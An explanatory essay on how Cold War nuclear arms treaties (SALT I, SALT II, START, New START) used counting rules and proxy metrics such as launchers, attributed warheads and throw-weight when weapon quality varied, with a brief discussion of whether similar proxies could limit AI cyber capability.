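# Counting rules and proxy metrics in arms control when weapon quality varied, and whether they could work for AI cyber capability

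## What is a counting rule, and why do arms treaties need one?

A counting rule is a treaty provision that sets how a weapon counts against a limit, regardless of what the weapon can do. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote many such rules into their nuclear agreements. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. A Soviet silo holding an SS-18 missile, which could carry ten nuclear warheads, counted as one launcher, and so did an American silo holding a Minuteman II, which carried one warhead. The SS-18 also fell under some lower ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles, but it counted once under those too.

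Norris and Cochran estimate in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* that the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in 1983, each with ten warheads. By their figures, the SS-18s made up 22 percent of Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles but carried about 49 percent of the warheads on those missiles.

Negotiators accepted this knowingly. The two countries had built different kinds of forces, and the narrative history *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes the trouble negotiators had in equating one category of weapon with another. They also had to find limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. Launchers are large and sit in known places, so the negotiators limited launchers as a proxy metric. A proxy metric is a quantity that the parties can observe and agree on, used in place of the military potential that worries them.

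### The weapons

The forces in question consisted of three kinds of weapon. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and, by the SALT II definition, has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can carry bombs or missiles between continents. In treaty language, a "launcher" is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a ballistic missile, not the missile itself.

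A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. Its warhead rides in a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The first missiles each carried one reentry vehicle. Engineers then developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. After a MIRVed missile's main rocket burns out, a small guided stage carries the reentry vehicles and changes course between releases, so that each falls towards a different target. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) dates the first American missile of this kind to 1970 and the first Soviet ones to 1974–75.

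A few quantities describe what such a missile can do. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the stage that dispenses them and any decoys. Yield is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads fall, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate weapon. "National technical means" is the diplomatic term for the satellites, radars and other sensors of its own that a state uses to watch the other side from outside.

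### Why nobody could simply count destructive power

The obvious alternative to counting launchers is to add up destructive power. Analysts had formulas for this, but different formulas rated different weapons as powerful.

For cities and other soft targets spread over an area, the usual measure was equivalent megatonnage:

N × Y^(2/3)

Here N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. The exponent is less than one because an explosion spreads its energy in all directions, while a city is roughly flat. Eight times the yield therefore destroys only four times the area, so eight one-megaton warheads destroy twice the area that a single eight-megaton warhead does.

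A missile silo is a small target under thick concrete, and a warhead has to land close to destroy it. For that purpose analysts used counter-military potential, also called lethality or the K factor:

N × Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Accuracy dominates this formula. Halving the CEP multiplies the score by four, as much as an eightfold increase in yield would. (Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, puts the gain from halving the CEP at eightfold, which does not follow from the formula he prints.)

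Take two imaginary warheads, with the CEP in kilometres:

| Warhead | Yield | CEP | Equivalent megatonnage | Counter-military potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, inaccurate | 1 Mt | 1 km | 1 | 1 |
| Small, accurate | 0.2 Mt | 0.2 km | about 0.34 | about 8.5 |

Which warhead ranks higher depends on what the owner wants to destroy. The large warhead is almost as effective as three small ones against a city, but a small one is more effective than eight large ones against a silo.

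Estimates for real weapons show the same effect. Air Force Magazine's *Characteristics for Nuclear Weapon Systems, Circa 2006* (1992) reprints projections by the US Congressional Budget Office for two American submarine missiles, the Trident C4 and a version of its successor, the D5. Both carry 100-kiloton warheads, so each warhead scores the same on the area measure. One C4 warhead, with a CEP of 300 metres, has a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo, while one D5 warhead, with a CEP of 150 metres, has a 31 percent chance.

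Whole forces were as hard to rank as single warheads, because each side led on some measures. In November 1976, by the CIA's estimate, the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, equivalent megatonnage, missile throw-weight and the area of soft targets it could devastate. The United States led in missile warheads, in missile and bomber weapons combined, and in the K factor. The Soviet lead in missile throw-weight was wide, but the two sides were roughly equal when bomber payloads were added.

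The formulas also rested on choices. CIA analysts raised yields below one megaton to the two-thirds power but took the square root of larger ones, because very large warheads waste energy on the outskirts of cities. They had derived that adjustment from the layout of American cities and acknowledged that Soviet cities would give a different value. For the K factor, they capped each warhead's score to avoid giving extreme accuracy too much weight. The K factor also leaves out the strength of the target silo, which the other side can change. Leitenberg gives one Mk 12A warhead from a Minuteman a 96.8 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but a 59 percent chance at 2,000 and 26 percent at 10,000.

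With so many choices open, an analyst could tilt the result without inventing any numbers. Leitenberg criticises the 1976–77 edition of *The Military Balance*, a standard reference work, for leaving bombers out of its table of equivalent megatonnage, although they carried about half of all American deliverable yield. He finds a worse case in a 1978 study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, which compared the two forces on forty-one measures and left bomber payload out of all but two. Two governments negotiating a treaty would have had good reason to choose their formulas just as selectively. *Assessing the Capabilities of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Bennett, 1980) reviewed the methods in use and stressed that it was difficult to draw specific conclusions about a force from any of them.

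### What a treaty measure has to do

A poor scientific measure can still work in a treaty. Both sides must be able to observe it and define it in writing, and it should be hard to fake or evade. It must also correspond at least roughly to the danger, and both governments must be willing to sign a treaty that uses it.

Other states cannot reliably observe accuracy, the most important variable for attacking silos. A CEP is a statistic drawn from many test flights, and only the testing state knows for certain where it was aiming. *The Military Balance* declined to publish hard-target scores because its accuracy estimates were unreliable. A government could hand over its test records, but information that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses for the other side to exploit, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, citing the political scientists Andrew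 Coe and Jane Vaynman.

Launchers were easier to check. Under Article V of the 1972 accord on offensive weapons, in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* text, each party undertook to check compliance by its own national technical means. In practice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both sides used satellites instead of inspectors and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. According to *SALT II: Verification*, an American paper on the later treaty, verification is adequate if it protects the substance of the agreement, even if it doesn't catch every slight breach.

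Counting launchers required detailed definitions. The SALT II negotiators had to settle when a missile was a new type (one criterion was a difference of more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight) and which hardware counted toward its throw-weight. They also used type rules, which treat every item of a type as having the greatest capability shown by any item of that type. Lamberth and Scharre regard simplicity as a major advantage in arms control, but they grant that the American-Soviet treaties worked with complicated rules, partly because the treaties had only two parties and limited peacetime building instead of wartime use.

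A proxy needs the most support against evasion. Silos are expensive and hard to build in secret, but a state could keep to its launcher limit and still store spare missiles beside each silo. The two sides therefore agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* not to store extra missiles at launch sites or develop systems for rapid reloading. Soviet forces had apparently practised reloading some silos, although Norris and Cochran, who report this, thought it unlikely that anyone would manage it during a nuclear war.

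A count can become a worse measure of danger even if the counting rule stays the same. In 1969 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 1,044 ICBM warheads. The other ten launchers held missiles that carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders. Counting launchers was then almost the same as counting warheads. By 1975, after the spread of MIRVs, the same 1,054 launchers carried 2,144 warheads.

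Whether a measure was acceptable could even depend on what it left out. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 ICBMs and the United States 1,054. The Defense Department's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* explains the disparity by the American lead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy, none of which the agreement restricted. A measure that counted those advantages would have brought them into the bargaining. RAND's *Key issues for the strategic-offensive-force reduction portion*, written for the later talks in Geneva, treats the choice of measure as a matter of negotiation. It considers using a weighted composite instead of throw-weight alone because the composite would make the starting gap between the two missile forces look smaller and a deal easier to reach.

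### Three different things a limit can be for

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the purpose of the limit. Governments may want to reduce the destruction a war would cause. They may want to know how large the other side's forces will be in five years, so they do not have to build for the worst case. Or they may want to discourage a first strike by making sure neither side could expect to destroy the other's weapons before they were used.

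A cap on launchers mainly improves predictability, because each side's military planners know how many silos and submarine tubes they may face. It does little to reduce destructive power. According to Norris and Cochran, the United States went from 2,100 missile launchers and bombers in 1970 to 2,022 in 1980, while the number of warheads assigned to them rose from 5,239 to 10,608.

The same cap can increase the danger of a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 silos and an attacker wants to send two warheads at every enemy silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles but has only 1,000. If each carries ten, 200 missiles are enough and 800 stay in reserve. The treaty count is 1,000 on each side in both cases. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American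 ICBMs with a fraction of its own and then deter any reply by threatening American cities. Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin answered that the attack would not succeed and that no Soviet leader could count on the United States holding back. Leitenberg, who sets out both positions, thought most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated because they ignored uncertainty about how reliable and accurate the missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch.

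A better measure of destructive power would not have solved this. Under a cap of 100 units of equivalent megatonnage, a state could deploy 100 of the large, inaccurate warheads from the table above, for a total counter-military potential of 100. It could instead deploy about 292 of the small, accurate ones, for a total of about 2,500. Without either side violating the treaty, the threat to silos would grow about 25-fold while the threat to cities stayed the same.

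### The same problem for AI

AI cyber capability means what an AI system, with its tools and computing resources, can do to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The difficulty described here would be greater for a treaty limiting this capability. A one-megaton warhead releases the same energy over any target, and analysts disagree only about what that energy will do there. The effect of a cyberattack depends on what software the target uses, which flaws its owner has already repaired, and whether anybody is watching the network. An AI system might break into one company and fail at the next, and a software update can remove a weakness overnight even if the attacker hasn't changed. Because there is no agreed unit comparable to yield, there isn't even a disputed number to put into a formula like the two above. Lamberth and Scharre add that the term "AI" is open to interpretation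 and that compliance would be hard to verify in any software-based military system. One of the things they think states might restrict instead is computing hardware, which is physical and can be counted, as silos can.

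## How did the SALT agreements count missiles that carried different numbers of warheads?

The first SALT agreement counted launchers without accounting for how many warheads each missile carried. The second also counted launchers, but it accounted for warheads indirectly by setting lower ceilings for launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and restricting changes to the missiles themselves.

### The 1972 freeze

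The Interim Agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, and it left out bombers. It barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, which froze the Soviet Union's total at 1,618, including some still under construction, and the United States' at 1,054. It also allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine launchers, while the United States had 656. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical review from a conservative American think tank, every Soviet submarine launcher above 740 had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea.

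The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), apparently prepared for American officials, list the criticisms they should expect. One was that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers. Both sides did go on to add warheads without adding launchers, as these figures from Norris and Cochran show. (They count a cluster of warheads that cannot be aimed separately as one.)

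| Force | Year | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| American submarine missiles | 1970 | 656 | 656 |
| American submarine missiles | 1978 | 656 | 5,120 |
| Soviet ICBMs | 1972 | 1,547 | 1,547 |
| Soviet ICBMs | 1984 | 1,398 | 6,420 |

Norris and Cochran (1990) report in *Making A Virtue of Necessity* that the two strategic arsenals together grew by over 13,000 warheads after SALT I. By their count, the American total rose from 7,873 in 1972 to 12,477 in 1989, and the Soviet total rose from 2,573 to 11,320. Missiles carried nearly nine-tenths of the added warheads. Norris and Cochran credit the SALT agreements with making force trends more predictable, but they say the two governments set the launcher limits largely to accommodate programmes they already planned.

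Historians disagree about what the American government wanted from SALT. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship in which Washington's aims were far more competitive than the search for stability described in older accounts. If those scholars are right, the freedom to add MIRVs may have been part of the agreement's appeal in Washington, since the United States was about four years ahead in deploying them.

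Even counting silos led to arguments. In 1973 American intelligence found about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields, with the cylindrical shape and blow-away doors of missile launchers. The Soviet government said they were underground launch control centres, and in 1977 the United States accepted this and closed the discussion. The Soviet Union also fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers that new submarine missiles had replaced. It admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, and agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until it had caught up.

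A more serious dispute concerned missile size. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of "heavy". The American delegation announced a definition based on volume, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11s, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with SS-19s of about 100 cubic metres. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown by more than the agreement allowed, and the State Department concluded that the new missile did not violate the agreement. Each SS-19 carried six MIRVs, but its silo still counted as one launcher in the Soviet total.

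### Ceilings within ceilings

President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled the outline of a successor to the 1972 agreement at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, they agreed to limit each side to a total of 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Equal limits mattered in Washington because, after the 1972 agreement, Senator Henry Jackson had persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

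SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, kept those two figures and added others inside them:

| Ceiling | What counted against it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 from January 1981 | All ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles only |
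| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs only |

The treaty's totals also covered long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. Within each ceiling, a government could choose its own mix of weapons, but it could not build new fixed ICBM launchers or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet Union therefore stayed at 308 modern heavy launchers and the United States at none.

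The figure of 1,200 came from political bargaining. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko offered President Carter 1,250 at a meeting in September 1977. Carter held out for 1,200. The difference between 1,320 and 1,200 left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and he wanted to show Congress and the public that these balanced the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles. He had no formula for how many bombers equaled a heavy missile, and said he would have liked to propose 1,100.

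### Counting a missile by its type

The lower ceilings were useful only if each side could tell which of the other's silos held MIRVed missiles. A satellite can photograph the outside of a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the negotiators based the count on things the other side could see.

If a government had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if that type had also flown with only one. Once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, it counted as a MIRV launcher, and so did every other launcher of the same type except those for testing and training. If either side later built or substantially altered launchers, those for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the outside than those for other missiles.

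The counting rules sometimes overstated what was in the silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reconstructs the Soviet force from the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev. In 1984 the force had 308 SS-18s, of which 278 carried ten warheads and 30 carried a single 20-megaton warhead, but all 308 counted as MIRVed. Another 100 silos held old missiles with no warheads, and each still counted as a launcher. Norris and Cochran, who generally assumed a full load when they did not know the real one, credited all 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, which is 270 more warheads in total than the Soviet records show.

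### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule caused the most trouble at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976 that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind the Americans associated with the SS-19. American intelligence believed that some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s, which had no MIRVs, but had no hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all other launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, but they wanted these two fields treated as a special case because most launchers there held missiles without MIRVs.

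The Soviets had an obvious motive for their position, because counting all 180 launchers would use up 22 percent of the 820 places for MIRVed ICBMs, and by their account more than 90 of those places would go to missiles without MIRVs. When Gromyko met Carter in 1977, he called the American concern artificially contrived. He argued that American satellites could already tell the two kinds of launcher apart because the distinguishing features were in plain sight.

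Gromyko then accepted the American demand. According to the U.S. State Department record, he said that Moscow wanted an early agreement and had taken account of Carter's statement that there would be no separate limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union therefore gave up places under the MIRV ceilings for launchers at the two fields and kept the right to put MIRVs on all 308 of its heavy missiles. Gromyko called the decision "quite painful". The treaty counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas against the MIRV ceilings.

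The clause meant the Americans did not have to find out what was in each silo. It also removed any reason for the Soviet Union to keep the older missiles in those silos, because an SS-11 now counted as much toward the limit as an SS-19 with six warheads.

### Keeping the missiles from improving

A ceiling on MIRVed launchers would have had the same weakness as the 1972 freeze if the two sides could keep adding warheads to each missile. SALT II therefore capped the reentry vehicles on each existing type of ICBM at the highest number it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. The caps were four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19, ten for the SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III. Each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM with up to ten. The rule for submarine missiles was looser, allowing up to fourteen on any of them, the number the American Poseidon had carried in tests.

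These numbers capped Soviet ICBM warheads, which the 1972 agreement had not done. With 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, the Soviet Union could have 6,152 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. If it replaced the SS-19s with a new ten-warhead missile, it could have 8,200. Podvig reports that some American intelligence projections had put the Soviet ICBM force at up to 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have built that many without the treaty.

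The negotiators also had to stop either side from preparing extra warheads without openly testing them. A government could test a missile with ten reentry vehicles but have it perform twelve release manoeuvres, and so learn most of what it needed to carry twelve. SALT II therefore counted each release manoeuvre, even if the missile released nothing.

That rule applied only to tests after 1 May 1979, so the treaty lists the American Trident C-4 missile with seven reentry vehicles, the number it had released in tests. Norris and Cochran explain that the figure would have been eight if earlier simulated releases had counted. The United States had designed the missile to carry eight and planned to deploy it that way, which the looser rule for submarine missiles allowed.

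The rules also set minimum weights for reentry vehicles. A MIRVed ICBM could not carry reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already tested on its type, because lighter ones would leave room for more. On an existing single-warhead missile with a device for aiming the reentry vehicle, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight. Otherwise a government could have tested a large missile with one small warhead and kept the spare capacity for later.

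At the 1977 meeting, Carter asked for an end to the testing of all new ICBMs, because a government could test a new rocket without MIRVs and later fit it with MIRVs already proven on another missile. Gromyko wanted to restrict only new ICBMs with MIRVs. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. Besides the five percent test on size and weight, a missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. Flying an existing missile with fewer reentry vehicles did not make it new, even if this cut its throw-weight by more than five percent.

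SALT II also settled an old argument about silos. In 1972 the two sides had agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, without making clear whether this applied to one dimension or to both. The volume of a cylinder depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

- 15 percent more depth gives 15 percent more volume.
- 15 percent more diameter gives 32 percent more volume, since 1.15² ≈ 1.32.
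- 15 percent more of both gives 52 percent more volume, since 1.15³ ≈ 1.52.

Paul Nitze, who had been on the American negotiating team, told Congress that the agreement allowed the full 15 percent increase in only one dimension of the silo. SALT II limited the growth in volume to 32 percent, which is what his reading allowed if a government widened the silo. This limited missile size only roughly, because a silo needs less empty space around the missile if it uses "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine ignites. The Heritage Foundation paper quotes the defence analyst Colin Gray, who put the gain in usable diameter at up to 50 percent. SALT II also limited the missile itself, by defining a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, the Soviet SS-19. The Soviet Union could therefore keep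 the SS-19, which the Americans had complained about, but could not deploy a larger missile as "light".

The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. At seven each, the 550 missiles in service would have carried 3,850 warheads, compared with 1,650 at three each. SALT II records the figure of seven, followed by an American commitment not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. SALT II counted launchers, so neither number affected its totals. START counted warheads, so its negotiators later had to choose a number.

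### The throw-weight objection

These rules all left the Soviet Union with much larger missiles than the United States. Nitze and other critics considered this the treaty's central fault, because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or more powerful ones. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, had wanted the talks to correct the imbalance. According to the U.S. Defense Department's official history, he believed that strategic stability would otherwise gradually break down as Soviet planners realised that American ICBMs were easy targets.

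Some supporters of arms control also raised this objection. In their 1975 law review article *Vladivostok and Beyond*, Firmage and Henry argued for much deeper limits than the two governments wanted. They warned that the Vladivostok terms would let the Soviet Union field 6,700 or more land-based warheads by 1985, enough for a credible first strike on American silos. Their figure was close to the 6,420 Soviet ICBM warheads that Norris and Cochran count for 1985. At the time, the American lead in warheads offset the Soviet lead in throw-weight, but Firmage and Henry expected Soviet MIRVs to end the American lead. They proposed eliminating land-based missiles in stages.

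By the late 1970s, the critics were estimating how much damage a Soviet first strike could do. Podvig quotes an estimate that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with 210 of its own 1,400. The critics argued that after such a strike the United States would have no weapons left that could attack Soviet silos.

Supporters of launcher limits could answer that each side could check the other's compliance. Firmage and Henry themselves wanted agreements that national technical means could verify, because demands for inspectors had wrecked earlier negotiations. A cap on each side's total throw-weight would have required an agreed figure for every type of missile, and outsiders had to work out those figures from test flights. Negotiators did discuss such a cap, and the Federation of American Scientists lists throw-weight ceilings among the points in dispute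 before 1977. But SALT II used throw-weight only to sort missiles into types and to prohibit any ICBM larger than the largest already deployed.

A throw-weight ceiling would also have missed much of what the critics feared, because throw-weight does not measure accuracy. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles that began flight tests in 1977 had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. According to the Soviet records that Podvig uses, it was about 400 metres in the tests, and Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. By the formula for counter-military potential, the American estimates overstated each warhead's effectiveness against silos by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The critics had no access to these records, and the Soviet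 advantage in throw-weight was real.

### Compliance and the end of the limits

Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The force figures are largely consistent with this. In 1984, by Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBM launchers (150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s) against a limit of 820. At the end of 1985, the United States had 1,198 launchers for MIRVed missiles (550 Minuteman IIIs and 648 submarine missiles) against a limit of 1,200.

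The Reagan administration retired a submarine, the USS *Sam Rayburn*, that September, citing the treaty ceiling. Without the retirement, the American total would have been over the limit. The concession was real but small, since the submarine belonged to a class from the 1960s that the navy already planned to replace.

Meanwhile, the two governments were arguing about compliance. The Standing Consultative Commission, their body for such disputes, had dealt with the late dismantling of Soviet launchers in the 1970s. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. When Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of ICBM, encrypting test data and exceeding the total number of delivery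 vehicles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The second new type was the SS-25, which carried one warhead. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24, and it maintained that the SS-25 was a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. Whether the SS-25 counted as new depended on the five percent test, which compared the missiles' size and throw-weight, not how well they worked. Podvig's tables give both missiles a yield of 0.8 megatons, but a CEP of 1.8 kilometres for the SS-13 and 350 to 430 metres for the SS-25. By the formula for counter-military potential, the SS-25 was around twenty times as effective against a silo. If the Soviet claim about its size was correct, the treaty allowed that improvement.

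Encryption made such questions harder to settle. A missile under test transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its designers on the ground, and the other side can intercept them. In an earlier case, from the 1970s, American analysts broke the Soviet encryption of telemetry from the SS-20, a missile of less than intercontinental range. They concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast, and believed it could reach intercontinental range if fuel replaced the ballast.

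SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. To prove a violation, the United States would have had to explain which signals it needed, which would have revealed what it could intercept and understand. This problem affected launcher counts much less, because they relied mainly on photographs. Encryption mainly made it harder to verify the limits on throw-weight and new types, which the negotiators had added to keep a launcher count meaningful.

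Norris and Cochran count 2,548 Soviet launchers and bombers in 1979 and 2,540 in 1984. Both figures include a few dozen missiles on old diesel submarines that the treaty did not cover, but even without them both exceed the treaty's ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles. The Soviet force had not grown, but it stayed above the ceiling, which by the treaty's wording applied only once the treaty entered into force.

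Neither arsenal expanded sharply in the next few years. The American total was 12,386 warheads at the end of 1986 and 12,477 in 1989, after a temporary rise to 13,173. The Soviet total rose from 10,108 to 11,320, but the number of MIRVed Soviet ICBM launchers fell to 766, below the old limit of 820. Both governments were by then negotiating START, and new missiles took years to build, so three years is too short to show what either would have done without limits.

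## How did START and New START count warheads on missiles?

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Negotiators agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and a side's total was the sum of those numbers across its deployed missiles, plus an allowance for bombers. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the agreed numbers with a count of the warheads each missile actually carried.

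### Attributed warheads

START, whose formal title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, gave both sides seven years to come down to its ceilings. The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, lists where each side stood in September 1990 under the same counting rules:

| What counted | Ceiling | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
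|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| All attributed warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | none | 3,080 |
| Missile throw-weight, in tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

Two of these ceilings required cuts only from the Soviet Union. It had to halve its force of 308 SS-18s and cut its throw-weight by 46 percent, while the United States could have added more than 1,200 tonnes. START largely met the throw-weight objection that Paul Nitze and others had raised against SALT II.

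START used "warhead" as a unit of account, so a missile's warhead count could differ from the number of reentry vehicles it physically carried. For existing missile types, the count came from a database that both governments signed, and they had agreed on nearly all the entries by December 1987. The entries did not always match the highest number of reentry vehicles tested. SALT II had credited the American Poseidon with fourteen, but START counted it at ten. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven and deployed it with three, and START counted it at three. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed at separate targets, and START counted each of those missiles as one warhead.

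Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number of warheads attributed to it, or raise that number later. No missile could carry more than ten. As in SALT II, a simulated release of a reentry vehicle in a flight test counted as a real one.

The treaty also assumed that every deployed launcher held a missile. Satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo is empty, so this rule stopped a government from claiming that some of its silos were. As a result, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the silos of the retired Peacekeeper missile still counted after the missiles were removed. The treaty also counted 96 tubes on four Trident submarines, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

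The *Agreed Statements* attached to START contain the clearest case of the treaty counting warheads that a submarine did not carry. The United States wanted to keep up to two old Poseidon submarines for special missions. The Soviet Union could ask twice a year to see each submarine's empty tubes, and the crew then had to open all of them within a day and leave them open for at least twelve hours. Even so, each submarine counted as 16 launchers and 160 warheads until the United States dismantled the launchers.

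### The 40 percent rule

The data base could not include a number for missile types that did not yet exist. The basic rule for these came from SALT II and counted each new type as carrying the highest number of reentry vehicles with which it had been flight-tested. On its own, this rule would have rewarded a government for testing a large missile with only a few reentry vehicles.

START therefore set a minimum:

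minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 4,100 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 200 kilograms. Forty percent of 4,100 is 1,640, and 1,640 divided by 200 is 8.2. Each missile of that type counts as at least eight warheads, even if the government has tested it with only six. If the government had tested it with ten, it would count as ten.

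The 40 percent figure was a compromise. According to the American commentary, modern missiles use roughly half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the stage that releases them. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would count for more warheads than it could lift. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would have counted as ten warheads, so an efficient missile could have had room for two more than it counted for, although loading them would have broken the treaty.

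The rule didn't automatically cover missiles that released reentry vehicles in a "fundamentally new" way. The two sides would have to agree on whether it applied to such missiles. Until they agreed, each one would be counted as carrying the number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with, and each side could have only two such types.

### Deciding what a missile can lift

The 40 percent rule and the 3,600-tonne ceiling both depended on a reliable figure for throw-weight. The figure for each missile type was the greatest throw-weight it had shown in flight tests, but a government could keep that figure low by testing the missile with a light load. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, another part of the American commentary, explains how the negotiators dealt with this problem.

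For a new type, the figure also had to be at least the weight that the missile could theoretically carry 11,000 kilometres, if it was an ICBM, or 9,500 kilometres, if it was a submarine missile. The government that built the missile calculated this weight by its own methods, but every government had to assume that the Earth was a sphere that did not rotate, that the falling reentry vehicle met no air resistance, and that every stage started with a full load of propellant. The calculation could leave no more than one percent of the propellant unused in a solid-fuelled missile, or two percent in a liquid-fuelled one. These fuel rules prevented a government from understating what its missile could carry by leaving out some of the fuel.

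Another rule covered weight dropped during test flights. A government could fly a missile with a heavy load of scrap metal and drop the load just before the engine shut down. It would learn how the missile performed with a heavier payload without adding to the recorded throw-weight. The negotiators therefore counted everything that separated from the final stage during its last 1,000 metres per second of acceleration. Designers would learn little of use from a load dropped earlier.

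Early test flights often carry extra instruments, so the Soviet side worried that a missile might count for a payload it could not carry in service. START let a government disregard the first seven flights of a new type, provided that none of their payloads exceeded the largest later one by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

The negotiators wrote a separate formula for missiles whose final stage releases the reentry vehicles itself, because the weight of that stage also has to count. The Americans believed that only the Soviet SS-N-23 worked this way. Late in the talks, after the two sides had largely agreed on the wording, the Soviet delegation said that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, had this design. The United States accepted the ordinary formula for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to object if a similar design appeared.

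Each side checked these figures with its own satellites and radars, and had to announce two test flights of every new missile type in advance so the other side could prepare to watch. If they disagreed about a figure, they used the builder's number until their joint commission settled the matter.

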